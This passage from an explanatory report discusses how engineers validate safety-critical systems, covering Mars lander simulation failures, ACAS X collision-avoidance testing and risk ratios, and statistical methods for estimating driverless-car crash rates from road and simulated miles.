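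The designers of both landers also assumed in advance that if the measured distance to the ground disagreed with the estimate from the motion sensors, the radar or rangefinder was at fault. In both landings, the radar or rangefinder was right. A safer filter might have kept checking the rejected readings and accepted them again if they stayed consistent with each other and with a map. On HAKUTO-R, the software could also have detected later that the lander was still descending even though its estimated altitude was zero. By then the lander might not have had enough fuel left to land.

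### The hindsight objection

Investigators can always find some condition that a lost mission's engineers failed to test, because every simulator leaves things out. The missing simulation seems obvious once they know about the crater rim, but the engineers had to choose among thousands of possible tests without knowing which one would matter. A list of crashes also doesn't show how many similar omissions did no harm.

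Curiosity's successful landing in 2012 supports this objection. Way compared the flight with the 8,001 simulated landings and found that most measurements agreed well, but one early phase of the descent took 45.875 seconds, and the shortest time in any simulation was 46 seconds. Way attributes this to denser air or more drag than expected high in the atmosphere. The difference had no lasting effect.

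A more dangerous error came from the value for the strength of gravity that Curiosity's software partly relied on in the last seconds, which was slightly too high for the landing site. The rover came down about 0.1 metres per second slower than the intended 0.75. Way notes that an equal error in the other direction could have made it land at or above the limit of 0.85, heavily loading its wheels and suspension. The simulation had used a simple gravity model although a more detailed one was available. If Curiosity had been damaged, an inquiry would probably have called this an obvious omission.

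Similarly, Schiaparelli's parachute model would have been just as wrong if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds and the lander had survived. The board thought that probably nobody would then have found the other causes. Simulators therefore contain more mistakes than people find after crashes, and finding one after a crash does not prove that the engineers were unusually careless.

The main reply is that engineers can take some precautions without knowing what will go wrong. A check for negative altitude works whether the error comes from a parachute, a sensor or a mistake in the code. The board also suggested testing the next lander's software with a simple force that varied in size and direction, in place of the parachute's pull. Engineers can make this force stronger than the pull they expect without understanding exactly how the parachute behaves.

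Wider margins work the same way. Curiosity slowed down less than expected just before its parachute opened, and so lost about 340 metres of altitude. Way suspected thin air or a tail wind but could not be sure. The cause made no difference to the landing, because the site was low enough to leave plenty of spare altitude.

This reply seems right to me only for precautions that engineers can specify in advance, so it answers the objection in part.

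Wider margins require more fuel and mass, so engineers cannot widen all of them, and HAKUTO-R's filter was already a precaution against an unknown fault. The argument for guarding against such faults is strongest for Schiaparelli, where a negative altitude was impossible whatever caused the reading. For HAKUTO-R, the better precaution was to repeat the simulations after changing the landing site.

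### How the Mars 2020 team tested its landing

NASA's Mars 2020 mission, which carried Perseverance, had the same limitation. *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018) says that the team could not completely "test as you fly". The team divided the problem into separately testable parts and put every model in the simulation through a certification process. They also made a tree of all the events that had to succeed for the rover to land. Some of these events had no matching requirement, so a team that tested only the written requirements would have missed them.

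Schiaparelli's team had one simulator of the whole descent, but NASA's Mars programme requires more than one. *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell, 2018) describes a second simulator that the Mars 2020 team used to check the main one's results. A second simulator might well have helped Schiaparelli, because when NASA simulated its parachute with a more detailed model after the crash, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit. A second simulator gives less protection if it uses the same parachute model or wrong sensor setting as the first.

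The Mars 2020 team also planned tests with deliberate faults. *Flight Systems Verification & Validation* (Giovingo, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which the software had to land normally with every non-critical device marked as faulty. In another, the testers would make the main computer fail while the parachute was opening, and backup software had to take over and land the rover. Like the board's varying force, these tests do not depend on correctly guessing what will cause the fault.

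Other tests used real equipment to check the assumptions built into the simulators. JPL's *Preparing to Land Perseverance* (2020) shows the team testing the parachute in a wind tunnel, and NASA describes rocket and helicopter flights of the camera system that would locate the rover during its descent. A helicopter flight over Death Valley could expose a mistake in how that system handled real terrain, though it could not reproduce a landing on Mars.

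Perseverance landed safely in February 2021. Engineers can infer very little about the failure rate from one success, but they can learn more from the flight data. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) compared that data with the simulator's predictions, as Way had done for Curiosity, to identify which models to improve for future missions.

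## ACAS X, simulated air encounters and the search for collisions

The developers of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an imminent collision, could base their simulated encounters on real ones because radar has recorded millions of hours of ordinary air traffic. Engineers who simulate a Mars landing, by contrast, have few earlier flights to consult. The ACAS X developers also had failures to count, because no such system prevents every collision.

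### Advice from a table

Large airliners carry a collision-avoidance system in case air traffic control fails to keep two aircraft apart. The older system, TCAS, follows rules written by experts. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and, if they will pass too close, tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and that the effects of changing any one rule are hard to predict.

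ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for issuing each possible instruction or none, and the system picks the option with the lowest penalty. In ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, a situation consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and any instruction already in force.

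A computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach, when the penalty is high if the aircraft collide and zero if they do not. For each possible instruction one step earlier, it averages the penalties of the situations that could follow, weighted by how likely they are. It adds a small penalty for issuing or reversing an instruction, then moves another step back. The probabilities allow for random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and for pilots who react late.

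Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision and 5 to an instruction to climb. If climbing would cut the chance of a collision from 3% to 0.5%, the expected penalty is 30 without the instruction and 10 with it, so the system tells the pilot to climb. If climbing would cut the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%, the expected penalties are 4 and 6, so the system waits. Waiting avoids many unnecessary alerts but delays some necessary ones.

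### Drawing encounters from radar records

An encounter model is a probability distribution over the ways aircraft approach each other. To build one, engineers search radar records for pairs of aircraft that came close and extract quantities such as altitude, speed and turn rate. They then fit two Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each quantity depends on others. One network describes how encounters start, and the other describes how the aircraft's motion changes from one moment to the next. A program creates a new encounter by sampling the starting conditions from the first network and using the second to move the aircraft step by step. The networks preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster.

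The American model used nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a European version based on more than 12 million flight hours, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Where the records showed a TCAS instruction, the engineers removed the instruction's effect so that the simulated aircraft would not start avoiding each other before ACAS X acted.

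EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, generated 9 million encounters for its safety tests and equated them with about 30 billion flight hours. That is ten times as long as the failure-free test that a critical airliner system would need. The encounters can represent that many hours because most flying is uneventful. The engineers also made every simulated pair pass within 500 feet horizontally, which is in effect a form of importance sampling. ACAS Xa gives only vertical instructions, so it hardly changes the horizontal distance.

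The 9 million simulated encounters contain much less information about real traffic than their number suggests, because the safety model was built from only 22,876 recorded encounters. The networks can combine recorded features in new ways, but they will not normally produce a kind of manoeuvre that is absent from all the recordings. Such a manoeuvre could still occur in up to about 1 in 7,600 real close encounters, according to the zero-failure bound.

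### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

The automated check fails a run if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment, which engineers call a near mid-air collision. This is a strict standard, since Katz and colleagues report that fewer than one in ten such events would be an actual collision. The check does not detect unnecessary alerts, so engineers count those separately.

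The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system / probability without it.

A lower ratio is better, and a ratio of 1 means the system made no difference. The numerator includes encounters that would have ended safely if the system's instructions had not brought the aircraft together.

EUROCONTROL's simulated encounters, weighted to match real traffic, contained 3,835 near mid-air collisions when no aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. With TCAS, the number fell to about 4.9% of that total (the risk ratio), or roughly 190. With ACAS Xa, it fell to between 3.7% and 4.2%, or about 140 to 160, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast their own positions. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions than TCAS.

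American simulations gave similar results. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, list these among the comparisons with TCAS:

| What engineers counted | Simulated encounters | Change with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions, American radar model | 6.0 million | 20% fewer |
| Near mid-air collisions, a larger set | 75.2 million | 17% fewer |
| Aircraft receiving alerts | 293,101 | 52% fewer |
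| Instructions later reversed | 293,101 | 46% fewer |

A risk ratio depends heavily on how the simulated pilots behave. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) put the ratio for TCAS at 1.59% when both crews follow their instructions and 9.61% when one does not. That sixfold difference is far larger than the improvement from TCAS to ACAS Xa. In EUROCONTROL's standard simulations, every pilot obeyed the first instruction after exactly five seconds.

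The ratio also depends on the study. When both aircraft have TCAS and both crews obey it, EUROCONTROL's ratio is below 0.2%, about an eighth of the American one. The two studies used different encounters, and the European ratio covers only the risk from the system's logic. Comparing TCAS and ACAS Xa on the same encounters is more reliable than using either ratio alone, because many errors in the encounter model affect both systems similarly.

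### What the regulators accepted

RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. The SESAR research programme had drawn up acceptance criteria for Europe in advance. One criterion it called essential required ACAS Xa to tell pilots to change course in at least 95% of very close encounters. EUROCONTROL replayed 86 such encounters from real radar data. TCAS gave no such instruction in 2 of them and ACAS Xa gave none in 13, so ACAS Xa failed the criterion.

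The standards groups accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL explains that the missed cases involved aircraft closing very slowly, and that the safety simulations showed no harm from them. It adds that SESAR wrote the criteria to guide development, not to decide on approval. These arguments are reasonable, but the groups made the decision after seeing the result, so the criterion carries less weight than a limit fixed beforehand.

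ACAS Xa was also less safe than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system. The difference was so small that EUROCONTROL ran 6.6 million encounters for that case alone. It traced the problem to vertical chases, in which both aircraft climb or descend together. In these encounters, ACAS Xa sometimes gave an instruction that made the aircraft cross in altitude. EUROCONTROL judged this safety loss much smaller than the overall benefit and recommended accepting the system, with monitoring in service. *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023), from the European aviation safety regulator EASA, then proposed introducing ACAS Xa in European airspace. EASA later recommended allowing it as an alternative to TCAS, and FlightGlobal reports that airlines would not have to install it.

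Simulations equivalent to 30 billion flight hours tested only the part of ACAS Xa that chooses instructions for pilots. But engineers had used only tens of thousands of flight hours to validate the part that tracks other aircraft. Even 30,000 hours without a fault would leave an upper bound on the fault rate of 1 per 10,000 hours. EUROCONTROL mentions two recent TCAS tracking bugs that got past careful validation and took more than a year to find and fix.

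Flight tests covered some of what the simulations left out. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters and later operated the system across the United States for nine months. Katz and colleagues report that the nine months of flying showed that the tracking software and the early warnings that precede an instruction needed changes.

### Searching for a collision

Random sampling shows how often ACAS X fails, but it is a slow way to find out how. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes with adaptive stress testing, in which a search program plays against the system and tries to cause a collision. The search works like this:

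1. It takes the starting positions and speeds of the aircraft from an encounter model and keeps them fixed.
2. At each one-second step it makes a move by choosing a disturbance, which here is how the pilots manoeuvre when they are not following an instruction.
3. The simulator advances and reports how probable that disturbance was. The search adds the logarithm of the probability to its score, so improbable moves cost more.
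4. If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, the search receives a fixed reward. Otherwise it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed.
5. It repeats this thousands of times, concentrates on moves that have led to high scores, and returns the best run it has found.

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in a collision, the search gives the most likely one the highest score. Suppose one collision requires three moves, each with a probability of 10%, and another requires a single move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Excluding the reward, their scores are −6.9 and −9.2, so the search returns the first, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Without the penalty for improbable moves, it could easily return a collision in which a pilot suddenly dives at another aircraft.

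The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not read or set, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead. Replaying the same numbers let the search return to any earlier point in an encounter and try a different move.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 runs each and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They also searched 100 three-aircraft encounters with 1,000 runs each and found a near mid-air collision in 25 of them. Random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the search.

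In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted. An aircraft told to climb while it was above the other was below it by the time its pilot responded, and so climbed towards it. Other failures involved sharp turns, or pilots who first moved the opposite way from their instruction. Most had several causes. Lee and colleagues considered such encounters extremely rare in practice and noted that issuing instructions earlier would prevent some of them but produce more alerts.

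One kind of three-aircraft failure came from how ACAS X systems coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs so that one aircraft passes above the other. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. In these failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

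Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and, in a second search, 39 in which only TCAS did.

### Why a search gives no failure rate

The search made 2,000 attempts at each encounter and steered them towards a collision, so the 18 encounters out of 100 do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time.

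A failure rate is the total probability of all the runs that fail, but the search returns only the most likely failure it has found. If that run has a probability of 1 in a million, there may be no others or a thousand like it, so the failure rate could be 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. The counts of 28 and 39 don't measure failure rates either. They differ in the same direction as the results of the random simulations, but the search kept the ten best runs from each start, and the 28 ACAS X failures came from only 10 starts.

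An unsuccessful search does not give an upper bound either, because the zero-failure bound does not apply to steered runs or to hand-picked ones. Lee and colleagues say that in each of the other 82 encounters, either no collision was possible from that starting point or the search failed to find one.

### Proving part and sampling the rest

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a way to combine reasoning about a program with random tests, and so obtain a failure rate with a guarantee. Their tool, DiSE, works as follows:

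1. It divides the possible inputs into regions, using the conditions that appear in the program's own code.
2. A solver tries to prove that the program always passes, or always fails, throughout a region. If it succeeds, that region needs no more tests, and the tool calculates its share of real use from the input distribution.
3. Where the solver fails, the tool draws random inputs from inside that region only.
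4. It adds the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions to the full probability of any region it has not yet examined, and stops when the sum is small enough.

The result is an interval that contains the true failure rate with a stated confidence, such as 95%. An ordinary interval loses this guarantee if testers stop when the results look good. Ray and Thakkar use a somewhat wider interval that keeps it no matter when the tool stops.

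Their main example is a simple safety monitor that receives small numbers much more often than large ones. The solver proves that it works for every input below 50, which covers 99.43% of use. The other 0.57% depends on a condition too difficult for the solver. Suppose the tool draws 1,000 inputs from that region and all pass. By the ordinary zero-failure bound, the failure rate inside the region is at most 0.3%, so the overall rate is between zero and

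0.0057 × 0.003 ≈ 1.7 in 100,000.

Sampling from all inputs would take about 175,000 passing runs to give the same bound. If 20 of the 1,000 runs had failed, the estimated overall failure rate would be 0.0057 × 0.02, or about 1.1 in 10,000. The method can thus estimate how much a known fault adds to the overall failure rate. A search like adaptive stress testing could help identify which region to sample.

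Ray and Thakkar calculate that if proofs cover all but 1 in 1,000 inputs, showing a failure rate below 1 in a billion takes 3 million runs instead of 3 billion. But the method helps most when failures are rare and confined to a small region. DiSE beat plain random sampling on 64 of 126 benchmark programs and lost on the other 62.

Ray and Thakkar did not test the method on ACAS X, and the current tool could not use the ACAS X encounter models because they link quantities such as speed and altitude, while the tool requires inputs that vary independently. The guarantee also assumes that the input distribution is exactly right, so it does not cover encounters that the model leaves out.

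### Aircraft missing from the radar records

Encounter models become outdated as traffic changes. EUROCONTROL notes that airliners fly higher and often descend more slowly than they did when engineers built the previous European models. It also notes that the number of navigation points in one control centre's computer has since risen from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000. The previous model also did not adequately represent vertical chases like the one before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen in Germany, so engineers built a separate set of such encounters.

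Some situations are too rare to model from records. Fewer than 1% of recorded instructions involve two other aircraft at once, so EUROCONTROL could not build a reliable model of such encounters and ran no European simulations of them. In their three-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues had the aircraft start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The searches exposed the coordination problem, but because this arrangement was artificial, they could not show how often the problem would occur.

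The ACAS X versions for drones can direct them to turn as well as climb or descend, because many drones cannot climb quickly. For small drones, engineers have also proposed a smaller near-collision zone. This changes the pass/fail check, so the resulting risk ratios are not directly comparable with those for airliners.

The encounter models also need new sources of data. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) points out that earlier models relied on radar observations of manned aircraft. Katz and colleagues list maps of infrastructure among the newer sources. For example, a drone that inspects power lines will fly along them, so a map shows roughly where to expect it before anyone has recorded its flights.

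For aircraft that hardly exist yet, such as air taxis, engineers have to rely on expert judgement to estimate how often each kind of encounter will occur. If the experts expect a dangerous kind of approach in 1 encounter in 1,000 but it occurs in 1 in 50, the simulations will understate its contribution to the collision risk by a factor of 20.

Trials with real aircraft can reveal such mistakes, though they cover few encounters. EUROCONTROL (2026) lists ten exercises for remotely piloted aircraft: four sets of fast simulations using EUROCONTROL's encounters, four real-time simulations with air traffic controllers, and two flight trials. Once a system is in service, engineers can learn from every instruction it issues, because both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast a report of each one. Engineers can then add new kinds of encounter to the models, but only after those encounters have happened.

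## Driverless cars and crash rates too low to measure by driving

The developers of ACAS X could draw on decades of air traffic records and compare it with an older system. Driverless cars had no such record when their makers first wanted to put them on public roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to create one.

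Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles.

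Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles of driving can be enough to study injuries. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car safe by test-driving it before selling it, and would need other methods as well.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same places:

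| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

An independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

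Even this record does not settle the question RAND asked. The percentages imply that Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 2.9 per 100 million miles, far below the human rate of 21. For deaths alone, the bound lies between 1.1 and 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, depending on how many of the three were fatal. The national death rate in RAND's calculation was 1.09, so Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. It would be surprising if they didn't, given how much rarer their serious crashes are, but that is an inference from other crashes.

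The comparison also depends on where and when the cars drive. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust them for the time of day. None of the five areas gets much snow. The human figures also leave out freeways, and a very good record on city streets doesn't rule out a serious problem at freeway roadworks. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, and that the company paused freeway rides nationwide.

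All these figures come from cars already in service. Before releasing a new version or expanding to a new city, a developer still has to rely mainly on simulation. But a faithful simulation of ordinary driving contains almost no crashes.

### Drawing a hazard 10,000 times too often

Importance sampling deals with this by producing dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars on 1 trip in a million. Testers set the simulator to include the child in 1 run in 100. The hazard now comes up 10,000 times too often, so each failure it causes counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure. In general,

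weight = probability on the road / probability in the test.

In 100,000 runs the child appears about 1,000 times. If the car hits the child in 30 of them, the weighted number of failures is 30/10,000, or 0.003. Dividing by 100,000 runs gives a failure rate of 3 in 100 million trips. An ordinary simulation would have needed about a billion runs to produce the child 1,000 times.

This greatly reduces the number of runs needed, but only for that hazard. The other 99,000 runs are ordinary trips, and each counts as slightly more than one trip. If they all pass, the zero-failure bound on every other kind of failure is still about 3 in 100,000, a thousand times the estimate for the child, so it would be a mistake to report 3 in 100 million as the car's overall failure rate.

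The altered distribution can also miss a region of failures. Suppose the simulated children always come from the right, and the car has a fault that affects only children from the left. The estimate then omits those failures, and the results look the same as those of a sound campaign. Simulating children from the left at a hundredth of their true rate is almost as bad. Each failure involving them would count as 100. Most campaigns would contain no such failures and give too low an estimate, and a few would contain one and give far too high an estimate.

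In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) guard against this by drawing a fixed share of the tests, ε, straight from natural traffic. Most tests come from situations that a neural network predicts will make the car fail. The fixed share keeps every weight at or below 1/ε and ensures that the tests will eventually reach every failure the simulator can produce.

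"Eventually" may be a long time. If ε is 10%, a hazard that the network fails to predict and that occurs once in a million trips will come up once in 10 million tests. The testers would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it once, ten times as many as without the network. The network therefore speeds up the search for failures it predicts well but slows the search for others. It is also initially trained on results from a different driving program, because the one under test has not failed often enough to provide training data. Yang and colleagues therefore retrain it on new results as they come in.

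### Teaching simulated drivers when to be dangerous

One child is a simple hazard, but most crashes develop over several seconds as drivers react to each other. It is hard to decide by hand which of the drivers' actions to make more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide this.

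The simulated drivers around the car normally behaved like drivers in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the network could raise the probability that one of them would make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Each run then received a weight to correct for the change, as in the example of the child.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed at this task because very few moments in a drive affect whether it ends in a crash, so a network that learns from every moment gets little useful information. Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so they called the method "dense". They then tested a real car on two test tracks while a computer added simulated traffic around it. They reported that the method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. If that speed-up applied to RAND's problem, the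 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

To check the estimates, they also simulated natural traffic for much longer without the trained network and got matching crash rates. This is good evidence that the weights were right. But both sets of runs used the same model of how people drive, so the agreement can't show whether that model matches real driving.

### Reaching a rare crash in stages

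Subset simulation, which engineers first used to study rare failures of buildings and other structures, doesn't require anyone to choose the dangerous situations in advance. For a car it could work like this:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary drives and record how close the car came to hitting something in each.
2. Keep the closest 10%, which might be all the drives that came within 5 metres.
3. Make small random changes to these drives to produce 1,000 new ones that also come within 5 metres, in their natural proportions.
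4. Keep the closest 10% of the new drives, perhaps those within 3 metres, and repeat until about 10% of the drives end in a crash.

The probability of a crash is the product of the probabilities at each stage. With six stages of 10% each, the probability is 0.1^6, or 1 in a million, and estimating it takes about 6,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would need several million runs to produce a few such crashes. The method gives a failure rate as well as examples of failures, like importance sampling and unlike the adaptive stress testing of ACAS X.

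The method works well when crashes develop out of near misses. But suppose the car's cameras sometimes fail to recognise an overturned lorry. When they do recognise it, the car stops 40 metres away, so these drives don't look dangerous and the first stage discards them. The method then concentrates on tailgating and tight overtaking, and may never find the crash with the lorry. The 1,000 drives in each stage are also variations on 100 earlier ones, so they contain less information than 1,000 independent drives would.

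### Starting from a partial belief

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but with few or no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior belief that evidence supports, then uses whichever complete prior fits that part and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

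*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses RAND's numbers in an example. Before any road tests, an assessor is 90% confident that the cars' death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate, and wants to be 95% confident that it is no higher than the human rate.

The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at a hundredth of the human rate and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. Moving the 10% to a higher death rate would make it easier to rule out, since a very dangerous car would soon kill someone. The assessor thus starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe enough, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. If nobody dies in n miles, the odds grow by a factor of

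e^(n × (h − g)),

where h is the human death rate per mile and g is the engineers' goal, a hundredth of h. The odds have to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, and this takes 69 million miles. The same formula gives very different distances for assessors with less confidence:

| Confidence before driving | Starting odds | Miles without a death to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
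| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |

An assessor who began with even odds would need slightly more than RAND's 275 million miles. One with good grounds for confidence would need only a quarter of RAND's figure, and a sceptic would need nearly twice that figure.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires many more miles once people have died. To show that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, RAND's approach takes about 5 billion miles. If 43 people died over that distance, as expected under RAND's assumptions, conservative Bayesian inference would require 79 billion miles for the same claim, even with the 90% prior. However many miles the cars drive without a death, this assessor can never conclude that the death rate is below the engineers' goal, because nothing in the assessor's original belief supported that conclusion.

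The argument then depends on whether the 90% is justified. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* suggests looking at how often similar systems with similar checks turned out to be as safe as expected. It also points to back-up systems that do something simple, such as stopping the car. These may not need machine learning, and engineers can verify a system without it by established methods. Failure-free simulation can also raise the 90% figure, though no number of simulated miles can remove the doubt about what the simulator leaves out. Using simulation this way is sensible because the road miles then test the conclusion.

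### When the records don't show what kind of failure it was

Records from the road are also often incomplete. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides during a drive whether to intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Sometimes the records show that a failure occurred but not which kind.

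Knowing the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can matter a great deal after one. In one of their examples, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain the lost confidence, while one who does know needs about 10 trillion.

Knowing more makes the conclusion worse here because the assessor uses the least favourable prior. An assessor who knows that the failure was a false alarm has to consider the possibility that good monitors almost never raise false alarms, and that this one is therefore probably bad. In the extreme case, where the assessor has not ruled out that good monitors never raise false alarms, one false alarm reduces confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who knows only that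 there was one failure does not consider this possibility, and so ends up too optimistic despite trying to be careful. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and using the worst.

They also examine what happens if a car's decisions are not independent, which is likely when it makes many of them on the same stretch of road. In that case, a long run without failures raises confidence at first, but confidence starts to fall if the run continues, because it may mean only that conditions stayed easy.

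These results apply to a monitor, not a whole car, and the least favourable prior is often one that nobody would seriously hold. They still matter because an assessor who wants to reject that prior has to give a reason, such as evidence that even good monitors raise some false alarms.

### Choosing scenarios or simply driving

Most developers write a list of scenario types, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing, and simulate several versions of each rather than simulating ordinary driving at random. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* asks when developers can stop testing, how much risk remains then, whether testing by scenario is better at finding important faults than random driving, and how the simulator's errors affect these answers. It argues that developers can't answer any of these questions with current methods, because covering every item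 on a list doesn't give them a failure rate.

Whether scenario tests are more likely than random driving to reveal a fault depends on how common the affected situations are. Suppose there are 100 scenario types, each gets an equal share of the tests, and a fault affects only one of them. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 real situations, scenario testing covers it 100 times as often as random driving would. If it makes up a fifth of real situations, random driving covers it 20 times as often as scenario testing does. A fault in a common situation also does more harm, so a team can fix many faults found in rare scenarios and hardly change how often its cars crash.

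The same authors' method for checking a simulator against the road, which they illustrate with near-misses, has a related weakness. The simulator and the road can produce equal numbers of near-misses in quite different situations. If the event is rare enough, a small sample from the road will contain none, and a simulator that can't produce the event at all will match that sample perfectly.

### Scores from tests that no car could pass

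Many studies of driving software report how many failures a test method found. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that for many methods, nobody can say accurately how far these results reflect the software's safety.

Some failures are unfair because a search for dangerous situations can easily produce one in which no car could avoid a crash. At 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, so it will hit anyone who steps out 10 metres ahead. A score that includes such cases partly measures how unreasonable the tests were. Some passes are also weak evidence of good driving. If a car reaches a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive straight through, it passes whether it was driving carefully or recklessly.

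Li and colleagues also question two assumptions that let testers run fewer tests. One is that a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier version. The other is that a car that completes a manoeuvre would also complete it if it started partway through. Most of the eight openly available driving programs they tested did not behave this way. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar objection to stress tests of software in 1993, and it is more serious here. If a car can stop for a pedestrian at 50 kilometres per hour but fail to stop at 40, testers can't assume that a car that passes the hardest tests will pass the easier ones.

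Such tests can still be useful, because a crash that a competent driver would have avoided is a fault worth fixing, whatever the statistics. But as with ACAS X, the number of crashes a search finds doesn't measure the crash rate.

### Putting probabilities on the operating domain

Developers define where and when a car may drive, for example on city streets in any weather except snow. They call this its operational design domain. It usually lists what can occur but not how often, so it can't serve as an operational profile, which requires those frequencies.

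Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a program that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two careful testers each use 1,000 pictures:

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

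The testers made no mistakes, but neither result is the program's accuracy in Germany. Both could have calculated that accuracy, 90.7%, by weighting their results by the true proportions, as in importance sampling.

A road has many features, and many of them depend on each other, as fog does on the season. There are too many combinations for engineers to write down a probability for each. Wiesbrock proposes that they specify how common each feature is on its own and describe the main dependencies with simple functions. A program then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can use these probabilities to draw representative cases, decide how many they need, or reweight tests they have already done.

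The worked example is an automatic train, whose surroundings are much simpler than a car's. For cars, the frequencies would also keep changing as cities dig up roads and build new ones. The model can correct the proportion of roadworks in a test set, but it can't add a kind of roadworks that nobody has listed.

### How simulation enters Waymo's safety case

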